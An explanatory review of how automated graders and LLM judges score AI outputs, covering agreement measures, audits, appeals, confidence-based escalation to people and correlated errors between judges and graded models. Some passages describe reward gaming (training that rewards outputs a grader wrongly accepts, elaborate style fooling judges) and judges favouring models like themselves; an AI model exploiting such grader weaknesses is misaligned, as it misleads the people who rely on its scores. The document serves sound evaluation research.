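# Human appeal and escalation over automated graders in AI evaluation

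## How automated graders score AI outputs and where people come in

AI evaluation means setting tasks for an AI system and scoring its outputs. A single benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, can require thousands of scores, and developers rerun it for every new model. Automated graders, which are programs that score AI outputs without a person, now do most of this work. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls evaluations that use automated graders "increasingly central" to how organisations measure and compare AI capabilities, and cites scale and consistency as their attractions.

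People still write the tasks and the marking criteria, but they see only a small share of the scores. A case can reach them through escalation, appeal or audit. In escalation, the automated grader passes the case to a person or a stronger model. In an appeal, someone contests the score. An audit selects cases at random for human grading, regardless of the automated grader's result. Few settled rules govern these processes. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, an early 2026 request for comments on draft guidance, the US standards institute NIST wrote that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

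### Kinds of automated grader

The simplest automated grader is the answer matcher, which compares an output with a stored correct answer. It suits tasks with a few clear-cut answers. In an example from Anthropic's developer documentation, people have labelled 1,000 tweets by sentiment, and the grader checks whether the model gives the same labels. For software, a test suite runs the program that the model wrote and compares the results with the expected ones. Both graders apply a fixed rule, so they are cheap to run and their verdicts are repeatable. However, they can reject a correct answer if it takes a form that the rule's writer did not foresee, or accept a faulty one that happens to satisfy the rule.

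Free text needs more flexible grading. Early graders measured how closely an answer's wording resembled that of a reference answer. Leelawat and Griffin (2026) point out in *Watson & Holmes* that this method fails when a valid answer uses different words. The usual choice now is an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to score an output or choose between two, often against a rubric (the written criteria for the score). A reward model is similar, but developers train it on human judgements to return a number for any output, and they mostly use that number to train another model.

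The way an automated judge is prompted affects its scores. Leelawat and Griffin, whose benchmark adapts a detective board game, tried five prompts for one judge, GPT-4.1, on sample answers that five people had also marked from 0 to 3. Reordering the material in the prompt lowered the judge's exact agreement with the people from 86.5% to 85.2%. The best prompt, which included a rubric that GPT-4.1 wrote, reached 87.4%. Differences this small may be partly noise, but someone reading the final benchmark score would not notice the changes that produced them.

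Anthropic's documentation advises developers to prefer many automatically graded questions over a few that people grade by hand, even if the automatic grading is slightly worse. Adding questions reduces the effect of random grading errors, but not of mistakes the grader makes every time.

### One output from task to score

*LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for data analysis, shows a typical pipeline in enough detail to follow a single output through it. It tests AI agents, here language models that write and run code over many steps. Its 68 tasks contain 2,225 requests, about 33 per task, and later requests build on earlier results. Each request has reference code and a reference answer.

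The agent analyzes the data and returns an answer. An LLM judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, receives the question, the reference answer, the agent's answer and a list of rules. It must check only the fields the question asked for. Numbers must match exactly apart from trailing zeros, so 22245 matches 22245.00, but 0.12 does not match 0.125 unless the reference states a tolerance. A single wrong or missing field makes the whole answer wrong. The judge writes brief reasoning, lists any errors and returns a 1 or a 0.

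The rest is arithmetic. With *s* as the 1 or 0 for each request, *N* as the number of requests in a task and *M* as the number of tasks, the benchmark score is

S = (1/M) Σ over tasks [ (1/N) Σ over requests *s* ]

One answer wrongly marked correct in a task of 33 requests therefore raises that task's score by 3 percentage points and the overall benchmark score by about 0.045 points. Of the five models that Xu and colleagues tested, Gemini-3.1-Pro came first with 48.45%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose answers were graded by a copy of the same model, came last with 31.97%.

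The stakes of an automated score are lowest when it is only reported in a table of results. Developers also use evaluations to decide whether a system is fit to release, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends them as a way to find failures before users do. The more serious error in a release decision is the false pass, a bad output scored as good, because it lets a fault through. A false fail, a good output scored as bad, may hold back a system that works. Scores can also serve as training rewards. Reinforcement learning, the method behind reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, makes high-scoring outputs more likely, so a false pass that recurs during training teaches the model to produce more of whatever the grader wrongly accepted.

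### How often graders and people agree

The simplest measure of a grader is percent agreement, the share of cases in which it gives the same score as a person. It is easy to understand, but a poor grader can easily score high on it. If 95 of 100 outputs are good, a grader that passes everything will agree with a careful person 95% of the time while missing all five bad outputs.

Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

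κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement two graders would reach if each kept its own proportion of passes and fails but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the grader that passes everything, because its p_o and p_e are both 0.95. When scores lie on a scale, a weighted version penalises large gaps more than small ones, and *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) uses it for that reason. Correlation is a poorer substitute because a judge that gave every answer exactly one point less than people do would correlate with them perfectly but never agree with them. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) therefore follows its correlation analysis with a test based on kappa.

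A kappa of 0.65 is still hard to interpret on its own, because competent people differ over the same output when the rubric leaves gaps or quality is partly a matter of taste, and no grader can match them all. An automated judge is therefore usually considered reliable if it agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other on the same cases. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* calls this standard practice and computes kappa for all ten pairs among five expert annotators as the basis for comparison. Many judges come close to this standard. *DeepSurvey* (2026), on machine-written literature surveys, reports an average kappa of 0.646 between judge and expert, against 0.696 between experts. In the detective benchmark, people gave identical marks 88.6% of the time, barely more than the 87.4% for the best judge prompt.

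The comparison matters most where grading is hard, as in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work from 44 occupations. Experts from the relevant occupation read a request and its reference files, then ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work, some by models and one by a human professional. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The team also trained a cheaper automated grader, based on GPT-5, to make the same comparisons for the 220 tasks that OpenAI published.

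A score in GDPval is 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0 if it prefers the human's and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement on a case is 1 minus the absolute difference between two scores, so a win against a tie counts as half an agreement. On average, the automated grader agreed with an expert 65.7% of the time, and two experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues considered kappa less suitable for ordered scores, although weighted kappa is meant for them. Without a correction for chance, the five-point gap looks smaller than it is, because a grader that chose between win and loss by coin toss would average 50% whatever the experts thought. Above that baseline, the automated grader's agreement is about three quarters of the experts' (15.7 points against 20.8).

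Both kinds of agreement were highest on the work of weaker models, which graders can more easily tell from a professional's. The automated grader did worse on the outputs of capable OpenAI models, and Patwardhan and colleagues link this to evidence that language models often favour their own responses. An average measured on last year's models may therefore overstate how well a grader scores newer, better ones. OpenAI does not treat the automated grader as a full substitute for experts.

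Other studies show that agreement between automated judges and people depends heavily on which people and which part of the rubric are used in the comparison. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found agreement between judges and experts from 0.66 to 0.96 across 13 studies, with a median of 0.83. In one of those studies, the same judge scored 0.83 when it had to match at least one expert and 0.51 when it had to match the majority. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested a panel of three judges on replies to users who show signs of psychosis. The panel's majority vote reached a kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus overall, but kappa ranged from 0.34 to 0.97 on single criteria. A developer who relied on the overall figure would miss the weak agreement on at least one criterion.

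Graders with equal agreement rates can produce quite different errors in the final score. Two people who disagree often err in different directions, so their mistakes partly cancel over many cases. A single judge model scores every case, so any bias in its verdicts adds up. Only a breakdown by type of error will reveal the difference.

### The LongDS-Bench audit, projected onto 10,000 outputs

Xu and colleagues checked their automated judge on 450 answers, half of which it had marked correct and half incorrect. People graded the same answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. They agreed with the judge on 93.11% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.8623, which makes it a good grader by most standards. Of the judge's 31 errors, 22 were false passes and 9 were false fails.

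The table below applies these error rates to 10,000 outputs, half of them marked correct. The projection is illustrative and does not come from a study.

| | Judge marked correct | Judge marked incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in the audit | 225 | 225 | 450 |
| Judge wrong in the audit | 22 (9.8%) | 9 (4.0%) | 31 (6.9%) |
| Outputs in the projection | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Judge wrong in the projection | 489 false passes | 200 false fails | 689 |
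| Judge right in the projection | 4,511 | 4,800 | 9,311 |

The judge marks 50% of the outputs correct. The true figure is 47.1% (4,511 plus 200), so the score overstates the graded system's accuracy by almost three percentage points. Nearly one in ten of the outputs marked correct is wrong.

These numbers are rough. With 225 answers in each group, the 95% confidence intervals are about 330 to 720 false passes and about 110 to 370 false fails. Only one annotator graded each answer, so some of the 31 errors may be the annotator's. The source's text reports 225 answers in each group, but the rows of its results table add up to 229 and 221. Using the table's counts, the projection would be 480 false passes and 204 false fails, only a slight difference.

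The even split matters more, because Xu and colleagues chose it for the audit and a real benchmark run will have a different mix. If the judge marked only 30% of the 10,000 outputs correct, the same error rates would yield 293 false passes and 280 false fails. These errors would almost cancel out in the average, but 573 individual scores would still be wrong.

### What each route to a person is for

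An audit measures how accurate the grader is. Because the sample is chosen without regard to how doubtful each case looks, it can reveal errors that nobody suspected, and reviewers can use it to estimate the grader's error rate on the outputs that no person saw. But an audit corrects few errors itself, since checking 450 of the 10,000 outputs would find about 31 of the 689 errors and leave about 658 in place.

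Appeals depend on someone having a reason to complain. In the example, the developer of the graded system would gladly contest the 200 false fails but gains nothing by reporting the 489 false passes. However, an appeal can challenge the task itself, which a check of the answer against the reference cannot do. Even careful work can produce faulty tasks. While building LongDS-Bench, Xu and colleagues compared a coding agent's answers with their own reference answers and inspected the mismatches by hand for ambiguous wording, missing information and errors in the reference code. They revised the faulty tasks they could repair and discarded the others. Any such fault that remains in a published benchmark will turn a good answer into a false fail, even if the judge follows its rules exactly.

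Escalation is meant to correct individual cases before their scores count. Its crudest form is a list of tasks that the automated grader should not score. Patwardhan and colleagues marked 12 of their 220 published tasks as ungradable by machine, for reasons such as the grader having no internet access and being able to run only Python code, so only experts can grade them. More often, a case is escalated when there are signs that its grade is in doubt, such as a low confidence estimate from the grader or different scores from two graders.

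The time experts have available limits how many cases can be escalated to them. At an hour per comparison, the rate in GDPval, experts would need 10,000 hours to grade all 10,000 outputs and 500 hours to grade one in twenty. Five hundred cases picked at random would contain about 34 of the 689 errors. Escalation is worth the experts' time only to the extent that the cases the grader marks as uncertain contain more errors than a random sample of the same size.

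## Escalation when the grader is unsure

To escalate doubtful cases, a grader needs a confidence score for each verdict and a threshold below which it passes the case on. Both are easy to produce. Any language model will give a score such as 0.9 if the prompt asks for one, but that score is useful only if about nine in ten of the verdicts that receive it are right. A threshold that works on one set of outputs can also let errors through on another.

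### Accepting a verdict or abstaining

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, showed how to choose the confidence threshold so that the verdicts above it carry a statistical guarantee. In their method, selective evaluation, an LLM judge picks the better of two outputs and reports a confidence between 0 and 1. If the confidence reaches the threshold λ, the verdict stands. Otherwise the judge abstains. A higher λ makes the accepted verdicts more reliable but lowers coverage, the share of cases that the judge settles.

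The developer decides how much error to tolerate by choosing α and δ. The largest acceptable share of settled cases in which the judge disagrees with people is α. Where several people judged the same case, their majority counts. The threshold comes from a limited number of human-labelled cases, and δ is the acceptable risk that an unlucky draw of those cases breaks the guarantee. The guarantee is that

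P(judge agrees with people | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

holds with probability at least 1 − δ. With both set to 0.1, the developer can be 90% sure that at least 90% of the settled verdicts match the human ones.

The guarantee applies to average agreement across the settled cases, so it could still hold if agreement were 97% on easy comparisons and 75% on a smaller set of hard ones.

### Testing thresholds from strict to loose

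The method starts with a calibration set of a few hundred cases that people have already judged, drawn from the same source as the cases awaiting grading. For each candidate threshold, the developer counts the calibration cases at or above it (*n*) and how many of those the judge and the people disagree on (*k*). The observed disagreement rate is *k*/*n*.

That rate alone is a poor guide, because a lucky draw can make a threshold look safer than it is. Jung and colleagues therefore compute an upper bound on the true rate:

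R⁺ = the largest R for which P(Bin(n, R) ≤ k) ≥ δ

Here Bin(n, R) is the number of disagreements in *n* cases when each case has probability R of being a disagreement. The bound is the highest true disagreement rate at which the probability of *k* or fewer disagreements is at least δ. It uses the binomial distribution directly, so it is valid even for small samples, where the usual approximations fail.

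Testing starts at a very strict threshold, such as 0.999, and moves down step by step while the bound stays at or below α. The last threshold to pass becomes λ. The table shows four of the steps for an invented calibration set of 500 cases, with α and δ both at 0.1.

| Threshold | Cases at or above it | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 80 | 2 | 2.5% | 6.5% | Pass |
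| 0.95 | 140 | 6 | 4.3% | 7.4% | Pass |
| 0.90 | 200 | 12 | 6.0% | 8.8% | Pass |
| 0.85 | 240 | 18 | 7.5% | 10.2% | Fail |

At a confidence threshold of 0.90, the judge disagrees with people on 12 of 200 cases. If the true disagreement rate were 10%, a count of 12 or lower would occur only about 3% of the time, so the developer can rule that rate out. At 0.85, the judge disagrees on 18 of 240 cases. That is 7.5%, which is below 10%, but a true rate of 10% would produce 18 or fewer disagreements about 12% of the time, which is more than δ allows. Testing therefore stops, and λ is set to 0.90. The judge settles 40% of the cases and leaves the other 60% to people.

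Trying many thresholds normally raises the risk that a bad one passes by luck. A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of thresholds, so with a δ of 0.1 and 100 thresholds, each would have to pass at a risk of 0.001. Testing the thresholds in a fixed order makes this correction unnecessary. The procedure can end on a threshold whose true rate exceeds α only if it passes the first such threshold it reaches, and the chance of that is at most δ.

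For the LongDS-Bench audit described above, in which the judge made 31 errors on 450 answers, the same calculation gives an upper bound of 8.7% on the error rate. This judge would therefore meet a 10% limit without abstaining. But it made 22 errors on the 225 answers it marked correct, and the bound for those answers is 12.8%. A developer who worries mainly about false passes would need to calibrate a separate threshold for passing verdicts.

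### Confidence from simulated annotators

The guarantee holds for almost any confidence score, as long as disagreement tends to rise as the score falls. But if wrong verdicts score nearly as high as right ones, only a very strict threshold will pass, and the judge will settle few cases.

Jung and colleagues tested two common measures of a model's confidence in its verdict: the probability it assigns to the verdict, and the number it gives when asked how confident it is. Both were far too high. On AlpacaEval, a set of paired chatbot answers, GPT-4-turbo's confidence differed from its actual rate of agreement with people by about 22 percentage points on average, whichever measure was used.

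Their alternative, Simulated Annotators, imitates a panel. The judge receives the same case several times, usually five. Each prompt also contains a few example comparisons together with the choices that one particular human annotator made on them, and asks for that annotator's likely verdict on the new case. The confidence is the highest average probability across the *N* prompts:

c(x) = max over verdicts y of (1/N) Σ over annotators j of p(y | x, examples from j)

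If the simulated annotators split, the average is low and the judge abstains. On AlpacaEval, simulating annotators reduced the gap from about 22 points to 9.5. It also improved the ranking of cases, which matters more for escalation. A standard measure of ranking is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless score has an AUROC of 0.5. GPT-4-turbo's AUROC was 0.64 when its confidence was the probability of its verdict, and 0.72 with simulated annotators.

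Imitating individual people explains only a small part of this improvement. When Jung and colleagues assigned the example choices at random, the gap still fell to 11.3 points. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from including examples and averaging over several prompts. This helps developers who have no record of individual annotators' choices, but the extra prompts cost money. On chatbot answers, the full method with five simulated annotators cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4-turbo once about every case.

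### Cascades and the cases they leave

A better judge may easily settle a case that another cannot. Jung and colleagues arranged three models in a cascade, starting with the cheap Mistral-7B, then GPT-3.5-turbo, then GPT-4-turbo. Each model settles the cases it is confident about and passes on the rest. They calibrated each model's confidence threshold only on the cases that earlier models left, and limited the chance that its disagreement rate exceeds α to δ/3. The cascade's overall disagreement rate is a weighted average of the three models' rates, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. The chance that any of the three exceeds α is at most three times δ/3, or δ, so the original guarantee holds for the whole cascade.

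The main test of the cascade used 1,000 random splits of TL;DR, a set of paired summaries of online posts, with a target of 90% agreement and 500 calibration cases. The cascade settled 55.7% of the cases on average and met the target in 90.8% of the runs, above the 90% that a δ of 0.1 should ensure. GPT-4-turbo without abstention settled every case and never met the target. Accepting only the GPT-4-turbo judgments with confidence of 0.9 or above met it in 42.0% of the runs.

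A developer could instead use the observed disagreement rate without the upper bound. With GPT-4-turbo as the judge, that approach settled 57.7% of the cases but met the target in only 47.5% of the runs. Adding the bound lowered the share of cases settled by two percentage points and nearly doubled the share of runs that met the target.

These judges are several generations old, and a current model would probably settle more cases without escalating them. The coverage figures are therefore out of date, but the procedure does not depend on the model.

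The experiment left the remaining 44.3% of TL;DR cases unsettled. A developer who needed a score for every case would have to have people judge them. Out of 10,000 outputs, that would be 4,430 cases, or 4,430 hours of work if each took as long as a GDPval comparison.

A stricter target leaves many more cases unsettled. Jung and colleagues calibrated the cascade on answers from one group of chatbots on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, and tested it on answers from another group. The cascade left 28% of cases unsettled at an 80% target, 45% at 85% and 68% at 90%.

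The cases the cascade leaves unsettled are also harder for people. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human judgements on each of 600 Chatbot Arena comparisons. On the cases the cascade settled, 90% of the judgements matched the majority, compared with 82% on the cases it left unsettled. This is some evidence that the confidence score picks up real ambiguity. It also means that a single reviewer's ruling is less reliable on the cases that get escalated.

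### JEV and GPT-6

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested the same idea with current models. The cheap first judge was JEV, a commercial service from TypeSafe that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text. JEV cost $0.044 per 1,000 judgements, against $12.18 for the stronger judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort.

JEV compares each pair of answers in both orders to reduce position effects, and Li and colleagues average the two results. The preferred verdict stands if its probability is at least 0.9. Otherwise GPT-6, a stronger model, judges the pair without seeing JEV's verdict. Li and colleagues leave open whether to add a final human review.

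The cascade's threshold was set on 96 labelled pairs and tested on 1,610 others. Most came from RewardBench, which covers ordinary preferences in chat, safety and reasoning. The other 270 came from JudgeBench, where the judge must work out which answer to a difficult question is correct. The cascade escalated 31.5% of the pairs and scored 93.4%, while GPT-6 scored 92.5% when it judged every pair. The cascade cost 41% as much as GPT-6. The gain of 0.9 points (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 1.7) was possible because JEV was sometimes confident and right where GPT-6 was wrong.

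The escalated pairs contained 85% of JEV's errors, and an escalated pair was 2.7 times as likely to contain an error as a pair picked at random.

The advantage shrank on harder material. In a live test, Li and colleagues fixed the whole procedure in advance and applied it to 570 pairs from two new sets. One was another part of JudgeBench, with answers from a different model, and the other was PPE, which pairs a correct and an incorrect answer to the same prompt. The cascade matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly, but only by escalating 74% of the pairs.

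| | RewardBench | JudgeBench | Live test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs tested | 1,340 | 270 | 570 |
| JEV alone | 92.8% | 81.3% | 76.1% |
| Cascade | 93.7% | 92.2% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6 alone | 92.4% | 93.0% | 90.2% |
| Share of pairs escalated | 25% | 65% | 74% |
| Share of JEV's errors among them | 82% | 90% | 93% |
| Error rate relative to a random pair | 3.3 times | 1.4 times | 1.3 times |
| Fee relative to GPT-6 alone | 27% | 67% | 76% |

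Confidence was best at picking out errors where JEV was already accurate. On the live test, the escalated pairs contained only slightly more errors than a random sample of the same size, and the procedure protected accuracy mainly by escalating most of the pairs. That is practical when the next judge is a model, but if it were a person, the same settings would send people between a quarter and three quarters of the cases.

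Using GPT-6 as the baseline also favours the cascade, because GPT-6 was the most expensive judge in the study but not the most accurate. On 4,850 judgements from three public benchmarks, the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.1% against GPT-6's 90.0%, at half the fee. A developer could have improved accuracy and halved the bill by switching judges, without a cascade.

### How many labels a threshold needs

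Li and colleagues use a different safety margin from Jung and colleagues. Their reference is the stronger judge, and they accept a loss of up to two percentage points against it. For each labelled pair they record *d*, which is 1 if only the cascade is right, −1 if only GPT-6 is right and 0 if they do equally well. They choose the threshold that escalates least while satisfying

mean(d) − 1.645 × s/√n ≥ −0.02

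where *s* is the standard deviation of *d* and *n* is the number of labelled pairs. The left side is a lower confidence bound, a pessimistic estimate of how the cascade compares with GPT-6.

In the live test on 100 labelled PPE pairs, the cascade scored exactly two points below GPT-6 at a threshold of 0.9. That would have satisfied a rule based only on the average, but the lower bound was −4.3 points, so the procedure raised the threshold to 0.95, where the cascade scored no lower than GPT-6.

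Li and colleagues tested how much the margin matters by repeatedly drawing small sets of labelled pairs, choosing a threshold on each set and scoring it on the remaining pairs. With the average alone, the threshold lost more than two points in 40% to 50% of the draws, however many labels they used. This happened in about 5% of the draws with the lower bound and about 100 labels, and in fewer than 1% with a separate threshold for each benchmark.

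The formula is too optimistic when the cascade and GPT-6 do equally well on every pair in the sample, which is likely when the sample is small. In that case *s* is zero and the bound shows no possible loss. For 100 pairs, an exact binomial calculation of the kind Jung and colleagues use would still allow a loss of about three points at the same confidence level. The simulations suggest that this rarely does harm on these benchmarks, but the labels and test pairs came from the same pool, so the simulations cannot show what happens when the material changes.

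### What people decided about the disputed labels

In the JEV study, people came in at a different point, to check the benchmark labels. If a label is wrong, a judge that correctly contradicts it is scored as mistaken, which distorts any threshold a developer sets using those labels.

Li and colleagues took 990 items from RewardBench, JudgeBench and HaluEval, which tests whether given evidence supports an answer. They selected all 163 items on which either judge, JEV or GPT-6, contradicted the label, and added 20 on which both agreed with it. A member of the team then judged all 183 without seeing the labels or either judge's verdict. They had planned for a second person to do the same, but used a language model for the second pass instead. The model and the human annotator disagreed on 39 items, and one of the study's authors made the final decision on those.

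On JudgeBench, the rulings confirmed that GPT-6 was the better judge. The two models disagreed on 69 items, and people sided with GPT-6 on 57, sided with JEV on one, and reached no clear decision on 11. On HaluEval, both models contradicted the label on 26 items, and people decided that the models were right on 24 of them. Correcting the labels in the sample of 240 HaluEval items raised JEV's accuracy from 87.5% to 95.8% and GPT-6's from 86.7% to 98.3%, putting GPT-6 ahead.

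Correcting the labels changes how much escalation seems necessary. On the full HaluEval set with its original labels, the cascade needed a threshold of 0.99 to match GPT-6. On the 240 items with corrected labels, a threshold of 0.8 was enough, and the cascade escalated only 11% of them. A developer who uses faulty labels to set the threshold will therefore pay for unnecessary reviews.

The rulings also have limits. The annotator and the adjudicator belonged to the research team, and the adjudicator had already seen the overall results. People could not reach a clear decision on 36 of the 183 items. The selection also leaves out nearly all the items on which both models agreed with the label, so any error shared by the models and the label would have stayed hidden.

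### Errors made with high confidence

A confidence threshold can only catch errors the grader makes with low confidence. JEV makes fairly few of its errors with high confidence. When Li and colleagues compared the judges on single calls, 21% of JEV's errors on RewardBench and 12% on JudgeBench had a confidence of 0.9 or more. The figures were 41% and 25% for GPT-6, and 53% and 68% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

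If GPT-6 were the last automated judge in a cascade and people reviewed only its verdicts with confidence below 0.9, they would never see about two fifths of its RewardBench errors. Some of those may be errors in the labels, but people would need to audit a random sample to find out.

Writing style can make the problem worse. RM-Bench, another benchmark that Li and colleagues used, contains the same good and bad answers in plainer and more elaborate versions. When the two answers had the same style, JEV was wrong on 3.0% of the pairs where its confidence was at least 0.9. When the bad answer was the more elaborate one, the rate rose to 7.9%. GPT-6 was much less sensitive to style, so the cascade could still match it, but only at a threshold of 0.99, which escalated 76% of the pairs. Developers can seldom tell in advance how often the bad answer will be the more elaborate one, and training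 a system to score well with a judge may well make such cases more common.

On some material, no confidence threshold can identify which verdicts to escalate. Li and colleagues asked JEV, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 whether general chatbot responses contained fabricated claims, with no reference to check against. The judges agreed with the human labels on 54% to 56% of the responses, when guessing would give about 50%, yet their average confidence was between 0.91 and 0.96. JEV's AUROC was 0.498, so its confidence was no better than chance at separating correct verdicts from errors.

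*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found that LLM judges usually repeat JEV's most confident mistakes, so passing a confident error to another model may not help.

### Thresholds that do not transfer

The guarantee in *Trust or Escalate* assumes the calibration cases and the new cases come from the same source. An evaluation team breaks this assumption whenever it tests a new model, because the calibration set contains only outputs from older ones. Jung and colleagues simulated this situation with their two groups of chatbots. The cascade still met its target in more than 90% of runs at every target level tested, although it settled fewer cases than before (55% against 63% at the 85% target).

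That is reassuring about a change of model, but the test was mild, because the prompts came from the same website and the chatbots in both groups dated from the same period. Moving to a different kind of task is harder. To stay within half a point of GPT-6, the JEV cascade needed no escalation on RewardBench, a threshold of 0.8 on HaluEval, and a threshold of 0.99 on JudgeBench, where it escalated 90% of the pairs.

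A threshold chosen using a mixed set of labels can fail on one part of the mix without a visible drop in the overall score. Li and colleagues also built a cascade that escalates from JEV to GPT-5.6 Sol, and set its threshold at 0.7 using the same 96 pairs, only 32 of which came from JudgeBench. On new RewardBench pairs, the cascade did slightly better than GPT-5.6 alone. On JudgeBench it lost 4.8 points, though the rule was meant to limit the loss to two. RewardBench pairs made up five sixths of the test set, so a combined score would hardly have shown the loss.

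Even a threshold set on the right benchmark can work better on some parts of it than on others. PPE draws on five sources. On four of them, JEV's confidence separated its errors from its correct judgments tolerably well, with an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.81. On the fifth, which tests whether an answer follows explicit formatting instructions, the AUROC was 0.57, so escalating low-confidence cases there would find the grader's mistakes little better than picking cases at random.

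### Graders that hardly ever abstain

Some evaluations use no numerical score and let the grader answer "cannot judge". This leaves the grader to set how confident it must be to give a judgment, and a study of German medical questions suggests that many models set this threshold so low that almost nothing is escalated.

Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, collected 3,800 exam-style questions with five model-written answers to each. Ten physicians divided most of the marking among themselves, while nine LLM graders marked all 19,000 answers. Both groups could mark an answer correct or incorrect, or abstain if they lacked the medical expertise to judge it with confidence.

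The physicians abstained more often on harder questions, with a median abstention rate of 2.7% on the easiest and 13.7% on the hardest. Seven of the nine LLM graders abstained on no more than 0.51% of the answers overall. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, the two whose verdicts were closest to the physicians', never abstained.

Gemini 3 Flash was a good grader by the usual standard. Its kappa with the physicians' consensus was 0.694, close to the 0.709 for a typical physician compared with the other nine. But on the 200 questions that all ten physicians marked, about one in eight of its verdicts differed from the consensus. It flagged none of them, so a system that relied on abstentions to find cases for review would have sent none to the physicians.

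Two small models, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3-4B, abstained on 6.4% and 4.2% of the answers. They were also the least accurate graders, and their abstentions had little to do with question difficulty. Qwen3-4B abstained more often on the easiest questions than on the hardest.

The comparison with physicians is loose, because a neurologist may sensibly decline to mark a question about skin disease, while a general-purpose model has no specialty. The physicians also differed widely in how often they abstained on hard questions, and they agreed only weakly on which questions were hard. Philipp and colleagues also point out that the number of abstentions does not show whether the abstained cases contain more errors. Their graders ran at minimal reasoning settings, and more reasoning might have changed how often they abstained.

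Another option is to infer doubt from the grader's behaviour. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics*, though they tested it on university students' calculus work rather than the output of AI systems. For difficult problems, they ran the grader, OpenAI's o3-mini, three times on each solution, and the system flagged the solution for human review if exactly one run gave full credit. This method needs no confidence score or calibration set, but it triples the number of grading runs for those problems, and it does not flag mistakes that the grader repeats in all three runs.

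## Mistakes that graders share with each other and with the models they grade

When a grader makes the same mistake in every run, only a different grader that judges the case correctly can expose it. Graders have correlated errors when they make mistakes on the same cases more often than they would if their mistakes were independent.

The table compares three invented pairs of graders. In each pair, both graders give the right pass or fail verdict on 900 of 1,000 outputs.

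| | Independent errors | Moderate overlap | Near-total overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both graders right | 810 | 846 | 890 |
| Only one grader right | 180 | 108 | 20 |
| Both graders wrong | 10 | 46 | 90 |
| Agreement between the graders | 82% | 89.2% | 98% |
| Correlation of their errors (*r*) | 0 | 0.40 | 0.89 |

If two graders each make 100 errors on the same 1,000 outputs, a person could review every output on which they disagree. This review would catch 90 of each grader's errors if the errors are independent, but only 10 if the graders share the other 90. Someone without correct labels would still trust the graders with shared errors more, because they agree on 98% of the outputs.

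### Similarity beyond what accuracy explains

Two accurate graders agree often simply because both are usually right. An older measure, error consistency (*k*), corrects for this with the same formula as Cohen's kappa. The observed agreement, c_obs, is the share of cases on which both are right or both are wrong. For graders with accuracies a₁ and a₂, the expected agreement is

c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

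Two independent graders that are each 90% accurate would agree 82% of the time by chance, so *k* is 0, 0.40 and 0.89 for the three pairs in the table. In these cases *k* equals *r* because the graders in each pair are equally accurate.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out two weaknesses of this measure. It treats two different wrong answers as agreement, and it ignores how strongly each model prefers its answer. Their replacement for multiple-choice questions, CAPA, keeps the formula for *k* but redefines both terms:

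c_obs = average over questions of Σ over options p₁(o) × p₂(o)

c_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × average over questions of 1/(m − 1)

The observed term is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities. In the expected term, p̄ is the average probability a model gives to the correct option, and *m* is the number of options. A CAPA of 0 means two models agree no more than independent models with the same accuracies would.

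Goel and colleagues tested whether LLM judges favour models that resemble them. Nine judges, working without reference answers, marked free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult exam questions. The 39 models also answered the same questions in multiple-choice form, which gave an objective accuracy for each model and a measure of similarity (CAPA) for each pairing of judge and model. All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, and the correlation between similarity and score ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 after controlling for the graded model's accuracy.

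One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. When the questions were multiple-choice, Llama was more accurate, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%. The correlation between similarity and scores across 39 models undermines the common practice of trying to avoid bias simply by choosing a judge that is not among the graded models, though it does not prove that similarity causes the higher scores.

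Goel and colleagues also found that the mistakes of popular models become more similar as the models become more capable. An evaluation team that picks the strongest available model as its judge may therefore pick the one whose mistakes most resemble those of the best systems it grades.

### Judges that accept their own wrong answers

If a judge would have given the same wrong answer as the model it grades, it is likely to mark that answer correct, which inflates the model's score.

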